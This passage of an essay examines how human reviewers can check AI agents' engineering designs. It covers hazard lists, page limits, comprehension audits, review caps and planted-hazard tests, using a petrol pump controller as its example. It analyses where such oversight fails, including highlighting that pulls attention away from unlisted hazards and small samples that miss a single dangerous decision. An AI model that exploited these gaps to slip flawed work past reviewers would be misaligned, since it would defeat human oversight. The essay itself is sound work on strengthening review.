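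The assumptions need the same care. A proof about the pressure in a pipe is useless if it assumes that the liquid can stop instantly without affecting the pressure. If the assumptions contradict one another, an AI could prove any statement from them. Definitions can also mislead. For example, "closed" might mean only that the valve has been sent a command to close, which is all that the indicator light at Three Mile Island showed.

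This could let reviewers spend their three weeks on a few pages of statements, assumptions and definitions instead of thousands of pages of reasoning. But those few pages are harder to read, because a single wrong word can make a theorem irrelevant and many engineers can't read formal languages. An AI could translate the statements into English, but the reviewers would then need to know that the translation was right.

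Somebody also has to think of the property to prove. On Ariane 4, engineers could have proved that the horizontal bias value would always fit into 16 bits, given that rocket's trajectory. A proof assistant would have accepted the proof, and would have kept accepting it after they moved the software to Ariane 5, unless someone had updated the trajectory in the assumptions.

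## What works better than writing everything down?

A regulator can limit the length of a file. The United States has tried this with environmental impact statements, which federal agencies must write before approving a project that may significantly affect the environment, such as a large power line.

### Page limits on environmental reviews

Federal regulations used to say that the text of a final environmental impact statement should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for a project of unusual scope or complexity. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020), the average length of 656 final statements was 661 pages and the median was 447. About 7% had 150 pages or fewer.

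That count is a little unfair because it includes summaries, contents pages and other material that the limit didn't cover. When the council counted the text separately for 2018, 19% of statements were within 150 pages and 51% within 300. Appendices, which had no limit, averaged 1,042 pages across the whole sample, partly because some agencies put public comments there. The council suggests that agencies may write more when they expect a lawsuit, much as drug companies do when they list side effects.

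In 2023, Congress made the limits law. A statement may now have up to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and an environmental assessment, which is a shorter document, may have up to 75. Appendices still don't count toward the limits. The law firm Linklaters' *US debt ceiling legislation includes first NEPA reform in over 50 years* warned that appendices might grow as a result, and the consultancy ICF's *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* also predicted that practitioners would find a workaround.

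In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) found a "real, but modest" reduction in the length of impact statements for energy projects. Since the law changed, 83% of assessments have met their page limit, but 35% of impact statements have still exceeded 300 pages. The study did not measure appendices or document quality, so we can't tell whether agencies cut material or moved it to appendices, or whether anyone reviewed the shorter statements better.

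Patents offer clearer evidence that writers respond to a limit by expanding whatever the limit doesn't cover. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites several studies of this. A patent application contains claims, which define what the inventor wants to protect, and a longer description of the invention. After the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept their protection equally broad. Descriptions have been getting longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but effectively not for descriptions.

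Moving material to an appendix can be reasonable. At 500 words a page, 150 pages would hold 150 of the pump controller's 3,500 entries, and a reviewer could read them in a little over five hours. The other 3,350 could sit in an appendix for anyone with a question. But a page limit doesn't determine which 150 entries the author should choose, so entry 2,140, on the failed level gauge, could end up in either part. A limit on the whole record would be worse, because the designer would have to leave most decisions unrecorded.

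### What a short safety case should keep

After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave advised the British military to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming the aircraft were safe. Under his six principles, a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He wanted each type of aircraft to have one concise risk case, supported by a single register of risks.

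He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York. They wanted safety cases to focus on decisions about which risks to accept and where to spend money on reducing them. A safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should point out where it still needs work. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry, thought a safety case could refer to the detailed assessment of each risk instead of including it.

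Who writes a risk case may matter more than how short it is when nobody has recognised a hazard. Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to be "home-grown", with the people who operate and maintain a system having a major role in writing them. An AI agent that never considered pressure surges won't discover the problem by shortening its own record, but a mechanic who has heard a long pipe bang when a valve closed too quickly might object to entry 310 at once.

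This takes skilled people away from their usual work, and familiarity can also make them less alert. The Nimrod had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that, by Haddon-Cave's account, alarmed nobody because people had come to regard them as normal. The principles are Haddon-Cave's considered judgement after studying one disaster in great detail, not the result of a trial in which reviewers found more hazards in one kind of safety case than in another.

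### A list that asks for decisions

The two-part structure could work for an AI-designed pump. The agent would keep its full record of 3,500 entries, and reviewers would start with a separate list of perhaps 25 hazards. Each item on the list would have to require a decision from the reviewer, which is the test used in alarm rationalisation. The colour of a warning label would fail that test, so it would appear only in the full record.

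The failed level gauge might appear on the list like this:

| | Hazard 4: the tank may overflow if its level gauge fails |
|---|---|
| What would happen | The controller keeps using the last valid reading. If the tank is half full when the gauge fails, the pump keeps running and petrol overflows about four hours later. |
| What would prevent it | Nothing automatic. An operator might notice that the reading has stopped changing. |
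| What is uncertain | How often this type of gauge fails in petrol tanks. |
| Decision needed | (a) Stop the pump after 30 seconds without a reading. Brief faults will then interrupt some deliveries. (b) Fit a separate switch that cuts the pump's power when the tank is full. This costs £3,000 and takes two weeks. (c) Accept the risk and explain why. |
| Where to find details | Entries 2,140 (gauge failure), 871 (pumping rate) and 1,455 (tank volume) |
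| Decided by | Name, date, choice and reason |

Entry 2,140 covers only what the controller does. The item on the list also includes the consequence, which the reviewer would otherwise have to imagine. To work out the four hours, the designer had to combine the entry with two others, on the pumping rate and the tank's volume. A list organised by hazard can bring together facts that a record organised by decision tends to scatter.

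The reviewer also can't approve this item just by agreeing that it sounds reasonable. They can still choose (c) too easily, as the Nimrod team did when it classified the fatal fire hazard as "Tolerable". Asking for a name and a reason makes that a little harder and shows later readers who accepted the risk and why.

At an hour each, the 25 items would take 25 hours. The 200 standard questions about failed parts would take another 33 hours, so a single reviewer could do both in less than half of the three weeks. Most of the extra work falls on the designer, who has to trace each decision to its consequences. An AI agent could draft the list with little effort, as long as it didn't pad the list with precautionary warnings.

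I know of no direct test of such a list.

### What happens to everything else

Any list of hazards also affects how closely people read the rest of the record. Research on financial audits gives some idea of how. In many countries, an auditor's report must now include "key audit matters", short paragraphs on the issues that mattered most in the audit. Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018), in *The informational value of key audit matters in the auditor's report*, tracked people's eyes as they read company accounts. Each participant saw an auditor's report with zero, one or three key audit matters.

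The participants looked sooner at the parts of the accounts that the auditor had highlighted and gave them relatively more attention. When the report contained several key audit matters, they paid less attention to the remaining parts. Professionals respond to such signals too. When Jarvinen, Myllymaki and colleagues tracked the eyes of loan officers reading accounts in which the auditor doubted that the company could stay in business, the officers quickly found whatever the auditor's warning mentioned most explicitly. Eye-tracking records only where people look, so neither result shows that they understood the accounts better.

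Highlighting therefore helps reviewers find the hazards that the designer highlights, but may make the others harder to find. As an invented example, suppose reviewers would normally read 6% of a long record. Highlighting raises their chance of reading about a highlighted hazard to 95%, but lowers it to 2% for the others. Reviewers will then read about more hazards overall if the designer highlights at least 4.3% of them. Now suppose the record is short and reviewers would normally read 60% of it. If highlighting again raises the chance to 95% for highlighted hazards, but lowers it to 40% for the others, the designer must highlight at least 36% of the hazards for reviewers to read about more overall.

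Highlighting is thus an easy choice when hardly anyone would read the full record, but it is riskier when people would have read most of it. In both cases, reviewers become less likely to see a hazard that the designer overlooked, such as the fast inlet valve, which the AI agent thought was a safety feature. The designer has also had a chance to fix the hazards it highlights, so the most dangerous decisions left in the design may be among those it did not highlight.

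Reviewers can protect themselves by setting aside time for the rest of the record, or by working through their own questions before they open the designer's list. Both use up some of the time the list was supposed to save.

### Slowing the designer down

A company could also keep the documentation complete and limit how much new design work its AI agents submit for approval. Naito proposes a similar limit for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets anyone submit far more than before.

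Naito starts from the premise that the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. Otherwise, reviewers must skip some submissions or hurry through all of them. When a promotion leaves a patent examiner with fewer hours for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Under the proposal, an institution would fix its total review time, for example at 100 hours a week. Reviewers would take submissions in order, finish each one properly and carry the rest over to the next week. Submitters would have a quota. Anyone who exceeded it, or sent something unusually long, would have to give up personal time, for example by waiting 16 hours at an office that checks identities. Naito includes the waiting only to prove that such a scheme is possible, and hopes somebody will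 find a less burdensome one.

The drawback is delay. Suppose six reviewers can spend a total of 240 hours a week on approvals, and AI agents submit 2,000 new entries a week. At the earlier rate of about ten and a half minutes per entry, reviewing them takes 350 hours, so the backlog grows by 110 hours a week. After a year it reaches 5,720 hours, and a new design waits almost six months for review. If that design would replace a worn-out pump, the delay is hazardous because the old pump stays in use.

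Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but not for long if output keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years. In a simulation, the full scheme postponed the overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Naito chose the ranges for the simulation without data from any real trial. The advantage also mostly disappears if submitters learn to game the measure of length within about six years.

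The proposal covers institutions that can't control how much strangers send them. A pump company controls its own agents, so it could adopt a cap without quotas or waiting rooms. But it would have to cap the designs as well as the documents. If it allowed its agents 1,000 entries a week but let them make 2,000 decisions, half the decisions would go unrecorded. A cap on designs gives the agents a reason to make simpler ones, and a design with half as many decisions has about a quarter as many pairs of decisions that might interact.

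Competition makes it hard for a company to keep waiting for its reviewers, because it will release products later than companies that don't wait. The firm whose developers doubled their output let human review shrink instead.

### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check for companies that develop advanced AI. Their comprehension audits test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, no matter how much of it AI produced.

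Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study it, then call the people responsible to a meeting of about 90 minutes at short notice. Those people have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what they learned from testing it. They may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to answer questions.

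If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team had filled the gap in its knowledge. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything. The auditors would not blame individuals, since people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

The number of audits a company needs depends on how widespread the problem is. Suppose a fraction *p* of all contributions would fail, and the auditors pick *n* of them at random. Each one passes with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, all of them pass with a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

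**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If a quarter of contributions would fail (*p* = 0.25), the chance that all 17 audits pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, so the chance of at least one failure is just over 99%. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for about the same chance of finding one.

The same formula shows that a small random sample is unlikely to include a single hazard. Suppose one of 20,000 decisions is dangerous, so *p* is 0.00005. If the auditors examine 17 decisions at random, the chance that they pick the dangerous one is about 0.085%. To have a 99% chance of including it, they would have to examine 19,800.

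This estimate is too pessimistic because each audit covers more than one decision. If the 20,000 decisions are divided evenly among 200 components and each audit covers a whole component, 17 audits have an 8.5% chance of including the component with the dangerous decision. The auditors would then have 90 minutes for that component's 100 decisions, and would still need to ask about the dangerous one.

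Sampling works for detecting ignorance because ignorance may affect a quarter of the company's work, and checking any affected part will reveal it. A single hazard is in only one place, so a sample can easily miss it. Audits could still make the hazard less likely to go unnoticed, because people who know they may have to explain their work have a reason to study all of it. Bodkin and colleagues expect this effect and cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

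A reviewer can also understand a design and still be wrong about it. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement in a team's findings do not count as failures of comprehension. An engineer could explain the half-second valve and the reason for it, and pass without ever having heard of a pressure surge. An auditor who knew about surges might ask the right question, but the audit would then succeed because of what the auditor already knew.

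Nobody has yet used comprehension audits in practice, according to Bodkin and colleagues. They estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take the auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per audit, and the company's staff about 150 hours. A regulator could adapt the idea by asking reviewers to explain a design before they approve it. This would at least catch approvers who, as on the Nimrod, had not opened the file.

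### Planting hazards to see who finds them

A company can measure how well its reviewers find hazards by adding some to a copy of the record. It changes some entries to describe dangerous designs and counts how many of these the reviewers report.

Suppose the company plants 20 hazards in the pump's record. Ten depend on a single entry, like the failed gauge, and ten on a pair of entries, like the valve and the pipeline. The reviewers find nine of the first ten and three of the second ten, so they find 12 of 20, or 60%. They also find three real hazards that nobody planted. If they find real hazards at the same rate, the record contained about five (3 ÷ 0.6), and about two have not been found.

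That estimate is rough. With only 20 planted hazards, the reviewers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The reviewers are also good at finding hazards in single entries and poor at finding dangerous pairs, a difference that is more useful to know than the average that hides it. If all three real hazards were in single entries, the company has learned very little about how many dangerous pairs remain. If there were four such pairs, reviewers who find 30% of them on average would miss all four about a quarter of the time.

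The breast screening study by Evans and colleagues effectively tested this method by adding cases of known cancer to a hospital's normal work. The hospital could not have learned the 30% miss rate from its ordinary records. Naito recommends regular checks with planted errors so that an institution can notice when its reviewers are overloaded, but does not report a trial.

Planting hazards to test reviewers may overstate how well they do, because people find a larger share of the things they see more often. Adding 20 hazards to a record with seven nearly quadruples the number there are to find. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by spreading their cases over nine months. A company could plant one or two hazards in each of many designs, but getting a result would take longer.

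The company must also keep the altered copy away from anyone who builds the pump, and tell the reviewers afterwards which entries were false. Reviewers who know that the company plants hazards may read more carefully, but they may also dismiss a real hazard as a test. Requiring them to report everything they find would deal with that problem.

Planted hazards would also let a company compare the other remedies. One team of reviewers could receive the full record, and another the same record with a list of 25 hazards at the top. The list would include only some of the planted hazards. If the second team found more of the listed hazards but fewer of the unlisted ones, the company would know how much attention the list had drawn away from the rest of the record, and could decide how many hours reviewers should spend on the parts the list doesn't cover.
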